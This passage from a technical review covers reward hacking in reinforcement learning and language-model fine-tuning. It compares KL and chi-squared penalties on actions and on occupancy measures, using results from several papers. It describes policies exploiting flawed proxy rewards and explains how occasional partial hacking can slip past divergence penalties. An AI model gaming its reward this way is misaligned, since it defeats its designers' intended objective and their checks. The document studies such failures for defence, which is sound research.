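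$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}$$

and for a heavy tail it goes to zero as $t$ grows. For example, if the probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, a policy can raise its chance of scoring over a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$. That adds at least 10 to its average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same gain takes a KL divergence of about 10. If the true reward has light tails, it hardly changes, because the policy behaves differently only once in 100,000 responses.

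As Kwa and colleagues point out, applying KL divergence to occupancy does not remove this weakness. Chi-squared divergence does better when the variance is finite. In the example with tail $t^{-3}$, the policy's chi-squared divergence is about $10^8$, and the ceiling in the previous section implies that no policy could gain 10 at a divergence below 100 divided by the variance. If the tail is $t^{-1.5}$, however, the variance is infinite and the same construction drives the chi-squared divergence to zero as well. The correlation $r$ is then undefined, so the guarantee does not apply either.

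The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL coefficient is more likely to reach other policies. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because once proxy reward is high, making the rare hacks more extreme may raise it more than improving the usual response would.

They also searched for token sequences that score highly under a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search therefore found no way to gain much reward with a small KL divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, but it distorts tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks.

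Light tails are not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the proxy's error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper bound, then true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Without independence this can fail, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the proxy has large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones, so the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses, and selecting for them brings no improvement. They suspect that such dependence explains why true reward fell under optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

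### A wrong guess about a rare response

Bounded rewards cannot have heavy tails, but a KL penalty can still be too weak. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ can make a response up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}$ times as likely as under the reference. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this maximum factor to about $1 + R_{\max}/\lambda$. When $R_{\max}$ is ten times $\lambda$, the two factors are about 22,000 and 11. The paper's algorithm, χPO, obtains the smaller factor by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on comparisons.

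Their example has a single prompt and four responses. The reference gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as is the fourth response. There is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward may then favour the wrong one. The table gives the resulting true reward for $n = 1{,}000$, where the reference scores 0.25.

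| Penalty coefficient λ | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The KL penalty works at the largest of these coefficients, but below about 0.07 the policy does worse than the reference because it mostly gives the worthless rare response. With the chi-squared term, the policy stays above the reference until the coefficient falls to about 0.0005. Both methods can nearly double the reference's score here, so the main advantage of chi-squared is that the coefficient can be wrong by a much larger factor. The KL version fails at every coefficient in a more elaborate construction by Huang, Zhan and colleagues.

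They explain that chi-squared divergence measures how well the accuracy of a learned reward carries over to a new policy. The average error under the new policy is at most roughly the error under the reference times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. KL divergence gives no comparable limit. The later result of Liu and colleagues also supports this choice. The worst true reward consistent with a given correlation depends on the chi-squared divergence of occupancy, so no other divergence can yield a stronger guarantee from the correlation alone.

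### Agents that use tools and talk to users

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ once language models are trained on multi-turn conversations or tool use. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including every reply from a user or tool, the two KL divergences still match. The replies may be random, but their probabilities given the transcript are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the occupancy ratio. The lemma's requirement of a deterministic environment is therefore stricter than necessary.

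The penalties differ when many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as the contents of a computer's disk or the balance of a customer's account. Changing one token in a command can delete a directory, while completely rewording the agent's reasoning may leave every file as it was. An occupancy penalty can reflect this difference only if someone chooses which features of the world to compare. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) makes a similar choice for single responses. It describes matching occupancy over pairs of text and next token, but its method compares selected features of whole responses.

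Recent work on agents mostly keeps the penalty on actions or drops it. *VAGEN* (2025), a method for training models that act on images over several turns, uses a KL penalty towards the reference at each token. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which also trains agents over several turns, sets the coefficient of that penalty to zero. *TeamTR* (2026) fine-tunes teams of language models and indirectly controls which states they reach, through a bound on the occupancy shift that depends on the square root of the average token-level KL divergence. Standard bounds of this type become very strict over long horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they guarantee that no more than 5% of the policy's time shifts from some states to others only if the average action KL is below about half a millionth.

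*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) is the closest precedent for an occupancy constraint on language-model agents. It replaces the usual constraint on actions with one on occupancy. The aim is to keep errors from compounding by training an agent that has strayed into an unfamiliar state to choose actions that lead back to an expert's path. This is a form of imitation, and it does not show whether the constraint prevents an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of an occupancy penalty against reward hacking in language-model agents; the 2026 experiments of Opryshko and colleagues use gridworlds.

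## True reward measured at each penalty strength

The upper bounds limit how much a policy can improve, but trained policies may improve less in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. They trained policies on a proxy reward under penalties of many strengths and used the true reward only to score the trained policies.

### Five environments

| Environment | What the policy sets | True reward favours | Proxy reward favours | Reference policy |
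|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of some cars near an on-ramp | Short commutes | High average speed | Network imitating a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Level of lockdown | Few infections, light and steady restrictions, low political cost | The same, without the political cost | Network imitating real and hand-written government strategies |
| Glucose | Insulin doses | Low health risk | Low spending on insulin | Network imitating a conventional insulin controller |
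| Tomato | Moves of a robot on a small grid | Watered tomatoes | Watered tomatoes and, above all, reaching a sprinkler | Policy trained on the true reward, plus a 10% chance of a random move |
| Language model | Responses to prompts | High scores from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | High scores from a reward model with 70 million | Model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example responses |

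The pandemic proxy omits political cost, which has a weight of 10 in the true reward. The other three terms are in both rewards. Liu and colleagues list their weights as 10 for infections, 0.1 for the level of restrictions and 0.01 for smooth changes between levels.

In the tomato grid, the flaw is a single square next to the sprinkler, at the end of a narrow corridor. When the robot stands there, it perceives every tomato as watered, so the proxy reward is high even though the robot is watering nothing.

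In the four control environments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared six penalties, applying both KL and chi-squared divergence to action choices, state occupancy and state-action occupancy. They tried seven coefficients for each chi-squared penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, with five random seeds per setting, or about 300 training runs per environment. For the language model, where action and occupancy divergences are equal, they compared only KL with chi-squared, at nine coefficients each.

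Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the other training settings so that a policy with no penalty would hack the proxy, so the experiments don't measure how common hacking is. In traffic, pandemic and glucose, each policy started as a copy of the reference policy, so to match the reference, training only had to avoid making the policy worse.

### The best result from each penalty

The table gives the highest median true reward that each penalty reached at any coefficient. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

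| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.3 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
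| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In every environment, each occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy at some coefficient. The following shares are the best gains divided by the headroom, calculated from the published medians; they do not appear in the paper.

| Share of headroom captured | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
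|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best occupancy penalty | 84% | 21% | 86% | 124% |
| Best action penalty | 73% | 1% | −3% | 18% |

In traffic, it made little difference whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy. The best action penalty scored −1,290 with a standard deviation of 120 over the seeds, and the best occupancy penalty scored −1,150 with a standard deviation of 60. In glucose, all 21 settings of the action penalties had a median below the reference policy. The best was only 740 below, well within the variation between seeds, so a good action penalty did no real harm there but did not improve on the reference policy.

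The comparison slightly favours occupancy, because its best result is the highest of about 40 medians per environment, while the best action result is the highest of about 20. The clearest example is the pandemic figure of 21%, which comes from a KL penalty on state occupancy. The median for that penalty varied between −10.2 and −11.0 at seven of the eight strongest coefficients, with no trend. The peak is therefore probably luck, and a typical value of about −10.7 corresponds to 16% of the headroom.

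### Upper ends that are too low

In the tomato grid, a policy trained on a flawed proxy captured 124% of the headroom, so training on the true reward evidently missed the optimum. The penalised policy probably did better because of its reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made the reference policy by training on the true reward and adding random moves, so it already spent most of its time where the tomatoes are. A penalty for departing from it works like a set of demonstrations, which a policy learning from the true reward alone did not have.

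Correcting the reference policy's known defect also incurs only a small chi-squared penalty. The robot has five possible moves, so a 10% chance of a random move means that about 8% of its moves are mistakes. A policy that avoids all of these mistakes has a chi-squared divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.09 in its action choices. Tomato is therefore a favourable case for the method, because the designers gave the reference policy a defect that another policy could correct without doing anything new.

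Yet the action penalties captured little of this gap. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the 2024 version of the work, illustrates why with three policies on a similar grid. The policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the reference in KL divergence of actions than the desired policy is, but the desired policy is closer in occupancy because it and the reference both spend their time among the tomatoes.

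The estimate of glucose headroom may also be too low. The 2024 version includes an experiment that rewards a policy for differing from one known to hack, instead of penalising it for differing from a reference policy. Comparing the policies by their actions gave a glucose score of −10,370, far above the −43,410 from training on the true reward. If the −10,370 is correct, the glucose headroom is at least 62,270 and the best occupancy penalty captured at most 40% of it.

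That experiment gave mixed results elsewhere. Pushing occupancy away from the hacking policy scored −1,070 in traffic, or 90% of the headroom, better than any penalty towards the reference policy. In the other three environments, it avoided the worst outcomes but ended below the reference policy. Pushing actions away from the hacking policy still led to full reward hacking in traffic and tomato, but reached −8.35 in the pandemic environment, about 41% of the headroom.

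### Why the pandemic gain is small

The pandemic headroom is 9.61, but no policy trained with a penalty towards the reference gained much more than 2 of it. One possible explanation is that the proxy omits the true reward's political term. A policy trained on the true reward can learn to improve that term, but training on the proxy doesn't reward doing so at any penalty strength. If most of the headroom comes from that term, even a perfect constraint would not recover it.

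The constraint probably also prevents some real improvement. The 2024 version also measured early stopping, which trains on the proxy without a penalty and keeps the policy from the iteration with the highest true reward. In the pandemic environment, the median result was −9.18, or 32% of the headroom. So before it began to hack, the unpenalised policy typically reached a higher true reward than the median result with any penalty. This comparison favours early stopping, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, and the standard deviation over seeds was 3.86. Even with this advantage, early stopping did worse than the best occupancy penalty in the other three environments. It achieved 3% of the headroom in traffic and 36% in tomato, and fell below the reference in glucose.

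The results also depend on whether the penalty compares states alone or state-action pairs. With chi-squared divergence, the state-only penalty captured 16% of the pandemic headroom and the state-action penalty 11%. With KL divergence, the figures were 21% and 6%. A state-action penalty penalises a policy for choosing an unusual lockdown level even if the epidemic then follows a familiar course. The 2024 version concludes more generally that state occupancy works better where the true reward depends mainly on the state.

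Traffic shows the opposite pattern for chi-squared divergence, which reached 7% with state occupancy and 84% with state-action occupancy. Both traffic rewards include acceleration, which the policy sets directly, so a penalty that ignores actions misses part of what the rewards measure. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a KL penalty on state occupancy also ignores actions and reached 70%.

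### A cliff on one side and a slope on the other

The best results show little about how precisely a designer has to choose the coefficient, so the next table gives the share of headroom captured at each strength of the chi-squared penalty. It expresses the coefficient as a multiple of $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$, the proxy reward's standard deviation, using the values that Laidlaw and colleagues list for each environment. The pandemic column is for state occupancy and the others are for state-action occupancy.

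| λ as a multiple of $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ | Traffic | Glucose | Tomato | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4,210% | −313% | −199% | −3% |
| 0.02 | −4,143% | −186% | −196% | 11% |
| 0.05 | −3,857% | −71% | 119% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 60% | 123% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 86% | 124% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 74% | 103% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 32% | −139% | 79% | 16% |

In the traffic environment, increasing the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the median true reward from −54,350 to −1,350. There are almost no intermediate outcomes, because a car either merges or blocks the ramp. The median peaks at −1,150 when the coefficient is 0.2, then declines slowly at higher coefficients.

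The medians understate the risk near the penalty strength where true reward collapses. The standard deviation over the five seeds is 30,280 in traffic at a penalty strength of 0.1, and 4.71 in tomato at 0.05. Both are consistent with three runs doing well and two hacking the proxy. In that case, the mean true reward would be about −23,500 in traffic, ten times worse than the reference, and about 5.6 in tomato, slightly below the reference. The mean is the expected result for a designer who trains and deploys a single policy, so both settings would be worse than no training, despite medians of 69% and 119%.

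The KL penalties cover a wider range of strengths and show that true reward declines slowly as the coefficient rises above its best value. In traffic, the KL penalty on state occupancy still captured 39% of the headroom at 25 times its best coefficient, but at half its best coefficient it lost more than 40 times the headroom. The share captured by the KL penalty on actions fell similarly, from 70% at its best coefficient to 22% at ten times that value. These results alone would favour choosing a stronger penalty when the best coefficient is uncertain.

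Glucose is the exception. At a coefficient of 1.0, the median score with the state-action penalty fell to −113,300, well below the reference policy's −72,640. With the KL version, it fell to −127,300 at 20 times the best coefficient. These policies started at the reference, and an exact penalty of that strength would have kept them there, so the constraint itself cannot have caused the loss. A more likely cause is that ORPO estimates the penalty with a second neural network, and errors in the estimate can steer the policy when the penalty outweighs the reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found the estimate accurate for one glucose policy, so noise elsewhere in training may also have contributed.

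In tomato, imperfect enforcement of the penalty seems to have let the policy improve more than an exact penalty would. At the strongest KL coefficient, 16, an exact penalty on either actions or occupancy would leave practically no room for improvement. The action penalty gave a true reward of 6.13, close to the reference policy's 5.86, but the occupancy penalties gave 6.83 and 6.94, gains of a third or more of the headroom.

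With action penalties in the pandemic environment, true reward rose sharply between two adjacent coefficients, then levelled off without peaking. With chi-squared divergence, the median rose from −34.16 at one coefficient to −12.45 at the next, and stayed near the reference policy's reward at every stronger setting. Glucose followed the same pattern, with scores rising from levels that reflected severe reward hacking to slightly below the reference.

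### The best coefficient and the theoretical one

The best chi-squared coefficient was 0.2 times $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ in every environment, using the state-action penalty in traffic, glucose and tomato and the state penalty in the pandemic. For KL, the best multiple ranged from 0.3 in glucose to 1.6 in tomato. A designer who had tuned a chi-squared penalty in one of these environments could therefore have reused the multiple in the others, provided they also knew which kind of occupancy to compare. At 0.2, the traffic policy still hacked the proxy under the state-only penalty, with a true reward of −42,240, and the state-action penalty captured less than 1% of the pandemic headroom.

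In theory, the multiple should be $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. This equals 0.2 only if $r$ is 0.98, and 0.5 if $r$ is 0.87. It approaches 1.0 as $r$ approaches zero, so 1.0 is the cautious choice for someone who knows only that the correlation is positive. Unless the proxies in these experiments were extremely good, the best results came from penalties too weak for the guarantee to apply.

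The true reward lost to regularisation varied by environment. At a strength of 1.0, the state-action penalty kept 79% of the headroom in tomato and 32% in traffic, but only about 1% in the pandemic. In glucose, the policy trained with it fell below the reference, while the state-only penalty kept 53% of the headroom. At 0.5, the state-action penalty did better in the three environments where it works, reaching 67% in traffic, 74% in glucose and 103% in tomato.

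The correlations that Liu and colleagues used in their own experiments would imply stronger penalties than 0.2. They set $r$ to 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for tomato, which correspond to multiples of 0.95, 0.71, 0.44 and 0.92. They chose these values by training policies at several settings of $r$ and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, not by measuring the correlation.

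### Choosing the strength without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to find the best coefficients, a method Liu and colleagues call "infeasible in practice". A designer who could look up the true reward of every trained policy would need a penalty less, because they could discard the policies that hack. The best results therefore show what the penalty permits at the right strength, and a designer should not expect to match them.

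*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* tested a rule for choosing the coefficient without using the true reward, but only for KL penalties. As the coefficient rises, the trained policy's divergence from the reference usually drops suddenly at some point. The rule is to choose the coefficient where divergence drops most compared with the next smaller coefficient. The table converts the resulting scores into shares of headroom.

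| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | −3,913% | −113% | −1,325% | −47% |
| State occupancy | 70% | 17% | −295% | 38% |
| State-action occupancy | 76% | 4% | −373% | 37% |

The rule chose a hacking policy in all four environments when the penalty applied to actions, but it succeeded in three when the penalty applied to occupancy. In traffic, the coefficient it chose for the state-action occupancy penalty did as well as the best one. In glucose, both occupancy penalties ended far below the reference policy, so the paper's description of the occupancy results as close to the best is wrong there. The glucose scores improve gradually as the penalty grows, from about −600,000 to −49,000, so the largest drop in divergence comes well before the policy is safe. The 70% for state occupancy in traffic is also less reliable than it looks, because its standard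 deviation over the seeds is consistent with a blocked ramp in one run in five.

These results favour occupancy penalties more strongly than the comparison of best coefficients does. In traffic, for instance, an action penalty came within 11 percentage points of the best occupancy penalty when the researchers could use the true reward to choose the coefficient, but it left the ramp blocked when they used this rule.

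### Language-model feedback

The language model's best true reward was similar under the two penalties. The reference model's median true reward was 16.37, compared with best scores of 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. These gains cannot be expressed as shares of the possible improvement because there is no upper reference score.

The two penalties differed more in the range of coefficients over which they beat the reference. The chi-squared penalty beat it at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range. The KL penalty beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08, and the next weaker setting gave a true reward of 12.73, with severe reward hacking. This matches the advantage that theory suggests for chi-squared divergence. The experiment penalised the divergence itself, not its square root, so its coefficients are not comparable with those in the control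 environments.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the trained models' responses with the reference's. The results over five seeds at the best coefficients were as follows.

| Penalty | Median win rate | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| KL | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement, so the policy improved very little under either penalty. The chi-squared penalty was reliable, but in one of the five KL runs the judge rejected almost nine in ten responses.

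That failed run also casts doubt on the reward model used as the true reward. The five KL runs had a median score of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have scored below about 16.1. If the win rates come from the same runs, the 8-billion-parameter reward model rated the failed run about as highly as the reference model, while GPT-4o mini chose the reference model's responses far more often. In that case, a gain of 0.57 on the reward model's scale is weak evidence of better responses, and the win rates are a better measure of response quality.

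KL penalties on actions had mixed results in language models before this work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also used a large reward model in place of the true reward. They found that true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and that a KL penalty did no better than stopping early. In the later sweeps, a KL penalty could work, but only within a narrow range of strengths. The range was wider with chi-squared divergence.

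### Coefficients are not distances

The sweeps list true reward against the penalty coefficient, but the ceilings on improvement depend on the divergence the trained policy reaches. The same coefficient can lead to very different divergences in different environments. The tables therefore don't show whether the 84% in traffic is close to the largest gain possible at that divergence, or whether a better optimiser could have gained more without moving further from the reference.

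The closest evidence on distance comes from the 2024 version, which tested how well divergence identifies hacking. The researchers divided each training run into ten segments and labelled a segment as hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy. They then measured how often a randomly chosen hacking segment had a larger divergence than a randomly chosen non-hacking one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

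| KL divergence measured on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Actions | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Occupancy separated hacking from non-hacking policies better everywhere, and by the widest margin in glucose, where action penalties had failed at every strength. The near-tie in traffic also fits the action penalty's good result there. But a policy that barely departs from the reference also counts as not hacking, so a score near 1 may mean only that small departures are safe and very large ones are not. It does not show that a policy with a large improvement would be closer to the reference than one that hacks.

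## When no penalty strength separates improvement from hacking

In all four of Laidlaw and colleagues' control environments, policies trained with an occupancy penalty beat the reference policy at some coefficient. An appendix by Opryshko and colleagues gives the strongest evidence that the penalty can still limit improvement. They looked for a coefficient at which the penalised objective would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the reference policy and a hacking policy. In more than half of their settings, they found no such coefficient for any random seed.

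### Which coefficients rank the right policy first

The test compares three fixed policies: the reference, a policy trained on the true reward, and a policy trained on the proxy that hacks it. Let $J$ be each policy's return under the proxy, the only reward available in training, and $D$ its divergence from the reference. The subscripts say which policy is meant, so $J_{\text{true}}$ is the proxy return of the policy trained on the true reward. That policy ranks first if

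$$J_{\text{true}}-\lambda D_{\text{true}} > J_{\text{ref}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}-\lambda D_{\text{true}} > J_{\text{hack}}-\lambda D_{\text{hack}}$$

The comparison with the reference sets an upper limit on the coefficient:

$$\lambda < \frac{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{true}}}$$

The comparison with the hack depends on which policy is further from the reference. If the hack is further away, the coefficient also has a lower limit:

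$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{true}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{true}}}$$

If the improved policy and the hack are equally far from the reference policy, they incur the same penalty, so the one with the higher proxy return wins, which is normally the hack. If the hack is closer, the inequality reverses and $\lambda$ must be below the same fraction. That fraction is negative when the hack has the higher proxy return, so no positive coefficient works. The improved policy can beat a closer hack only if the hack has the lower proxy return, which can happen when training on the proxy goes badly.

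When the hack does have the higher proxy return, all three cases reduce to one condition. A suitable coefficient exists exactly when

$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{hack}}} < \frac{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{true}}}$$

A penalty strength can separate improvement from hacking only if the hack gains less proxy return per unit of divergence than the real improvement does. It isn't enough for the hack to be further from the reference policy.

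For example, suppose the proxy returns are 2 for the reference, 5 for the policy trained on the true reward and 20 for the hack, and $D_{\text{true}} = 1$. The table gives the penalised scores for hacks at divergences of 4 and 10.

| λ | Reference | Trained on true reward | Hack at divergence 4 | Hack at divergence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −20 |
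| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

If the hack's divergence is 4, no $\lambda$ ranks the improvement first, because $\lambda$ would have to be above 5 for the improvement to beat the hack and below 3 for it to beat the reference. The hack ranks first until $\lambda$ reaches 4.5, and then the reference does. If the hack's divergence is 10, any $\lambda$ between 1.67 and 3 ranks the improvement first. Such a $\lambda$ exists only when the hack's divergence is above 6, six times that of the improvement, because the hack's gain of 18 is six times the improvement's gain of 3.

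### Results in four gridworlds

Opryshko and colleagues applied the test to four small grid environments, each with its own exploit:

| Environment | Intended task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards by stepping on arrows | A faulty cell at the bottom pays 5, and the agent triggers it by moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell carries no penalty when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
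| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area | A switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |

For each of ten seeds, three networks were trained to estimate the long-run value of every action. The reference network learned in a safe variant of the environment that lacked the exploit, and was then frozen. Of the other two, one learned from the true reward and the other from the proxy.

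Always taking the action with the highest estimated value would make the reference policy deterministic, and almost any change from it would then have infinite divergence. The experiment therefore used two kinds of stochastic policy. The ε-greedy version takes a random action 5% of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. The softmax version gives each action a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its estimated value. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which some positive coefficient passed, with returns and occupancy measures estimated from 1,000 runs.

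| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, a suitable coefficient existed in 42 of 160 cases, about a quarter. The test allows a different coefficient for each seed, so even a 100% success rate does not mean that one coefficient works for all of them.

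The failure in Rocks and Diamonds probably comes from the size of the false reward. Once the switch is on, a rock gives ten times as much reward as a diamond. If the reference policy earned almost nothing, the hack would have to be roughly ten times as far from it as the improvement for a penalty to separate them. KL divergence can rarely be that large, since it grows only with the logarithm of how unusual a behaviour is. If the reference policy already collected the diamonds, there was little improvement to find.

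That second possibility is a weakness of the test. A seed counts as a failure if the reference does as well as the policy trained on the true reward, even though the constraint has prevented no improvement. The table does not distinguish these seeds from those in which a penalty would block a real improvement.

The results also depend heavily on the method used to make the policies stochastic. Switching from softmax to ε-greedy changes the result in three of the four environments, and not always in the same direction. Unless the values are rescaled first, softmax chooses an action worth 0.5 more than its only alternative just 62% of the time. A softmax policy can therefore act much more randomly than the network it comes from, and all three policies may poorly represent what training would produce.

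### A better policy or the best one

The test requires the policy trained on the true reward to rank first, so it ignores intermediate policies that improve on the reference. In the numerical example, no coefficient passes the test when the hack is at a divergence of 4. But suppose another policy reaches a proxy return of 4 at a divergence of only 0.2, perhaps by avoiding some of the reference's occasional mistakes. Any coefficient between 4.2 and 10 ranks this policy above both the hack and the reference. Its improvement in proxy return is two thirds of that made by the policy trained on the true reward. If true return rises in proportion, the penalty limits the improvement but doesn't prevent it.

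The pandemic environment may be such a case. Training with occupancy penalties achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement there, though it still beat the reference policy. The policy trained on the true reward probably would not have ranked first under any coefficient, because the proxy omits the political cost that this policy learned to reduce. Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policy under an occupancy penalty, so their table does not show how much true reward such training would have achieved in the gridworlds.

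### Hacking some of the time

In another respect the test is too easy to pass, because it includes only one hacking policy. Real training can also find policies that hack on some runs and behave well on others. Suppose a policy chooses at random, at the start of each run, whether to follow the hacking policy or the reference. Its occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs, so its gain in proxy return over the reference and the square root of its chi-squared divergence both grow in proportion to how often it hacks.

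This is why a hard limit on divergence would not fix the failed example. A limit of 1 excludes the full hack, which has a divergence of 4, and allows the policy trained on the true reward, which has a proxy return of 5. But it also allows a policy that hacks on one run in four, which has a divergence of exactly 1. Training under the limit would lead to this policy over the one trained on the true reward, because its proxy return is higher, at 6.5.

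Partial hacking can be a problem even when the test finds a suitable coefficient. Suppose the hack has a divergence of 10, $\lambda = 2$, and the hack and the improvement change the reference's behaviour in entirely different state-action pairs, so that the squares of their divergences add. A policy that hacks on 10% of runs and follows the improved policy on the rest has a proxy return of 6.5 and a divergence of about 1.35. Its penalised score is 3.8, compared with 3 for the improved policy alone. KL divergence penalises occasional hacking even less, because the KL divergence between a mixture and the reference grows more slowly than in proportion to the other policy's share of the mixture.

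### A coefficient chosen with hindsight

A designer could not run this test before training, because it uses a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' theoretical coefficient requires only the proxy's standard deviation and an estimate of $r$, but it can be too strict even when there is nothing to hack. They prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy within the reference's support improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain.

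Their construction for low correlations, set here to $r = 0.25$, gives the policy a real choice in 80% of cases. The reference takes the better action three quarters of the time, and that action is better under both rewards. Always taking it raises true return by 0.52 standard deviations, the largest gain possible for a policy at its distance from the reference. But it raises the proxy by only 0.13 standard deviations, because most of the proxy's variation comes from cases that the policy can't influence. The penalty at the theoretical coefficient is 0.50, so training would reject the change. A coefficient below about a quarter of the theoretical one would allow it, but a designer who knew only the correlation would have no basis for choosing that coefficient.

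### Two tomato results

Laidlaw and colleagues got one of their largest gains in a tomato-watering grid, where the best penalised policy scored above the policy trained on the true reward. In the version used by Opryshko and colleagues, no penalty coefficient separated improvement from hacking in three of the four settings, and only three seeds in ten had such a coefficient in the remaining setting.

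The most likely explanation is how the reference differs from a better policy. The reference used by Laidlaw and colleagues made 10% of its moves at random, and a trained policy could improve by dropping them with little increase in divergence. In the ε-greedy version of the other test, all three policies make random moves 5% of the time, so the policy trained on the true reward can't improve on the reference by dropping them. Any improvement must come from different choices, which may take it further from the reference.

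The exploits may also lie at different distances from their reference policies. The reference policy of Laidlaw and colleagues gains little by entering the corridor that leads to the sprinkler. The other was trained in a grid without the bucket, so its training did not discourage it from crossing the bucket's square. It may cross that square often, which would put the hack closer to the reference policy. Neither paper tests these explanations. The contrast also reflects different standards, since one experiment counted any measured gain and the other required the policy trained on the true reward to rank first.

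### Screening experiences instead of penalising distance

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which uses no distance penalty and selects which experiences a policy may learn from. Each experience records the state, action, observed reward and next state for one step.

Training starts with a set of experiences that contain no hacking. From these, one network learns to predict rewards and another learns the long-run value of actions. When the reward for a new experience is close to the prediction, the program keeps the experience without further checks. When the reward is surprising, the program makes two copies of the current networks and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs the two policies and scores them with the current reward and value networks, which it holds fixed for the comparison.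 If the policy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and resets the environment.

In Box Moving, a policy trained on the faulty cell's reward of 5 moves the box down. The current networks have learned that moving the box up is good, so they give that policy a lower score and the program discards the experience. In a control version, collecting the reward of 5 does not interfere with moving the box up, so the program accepts those experiences and learns the best policy.

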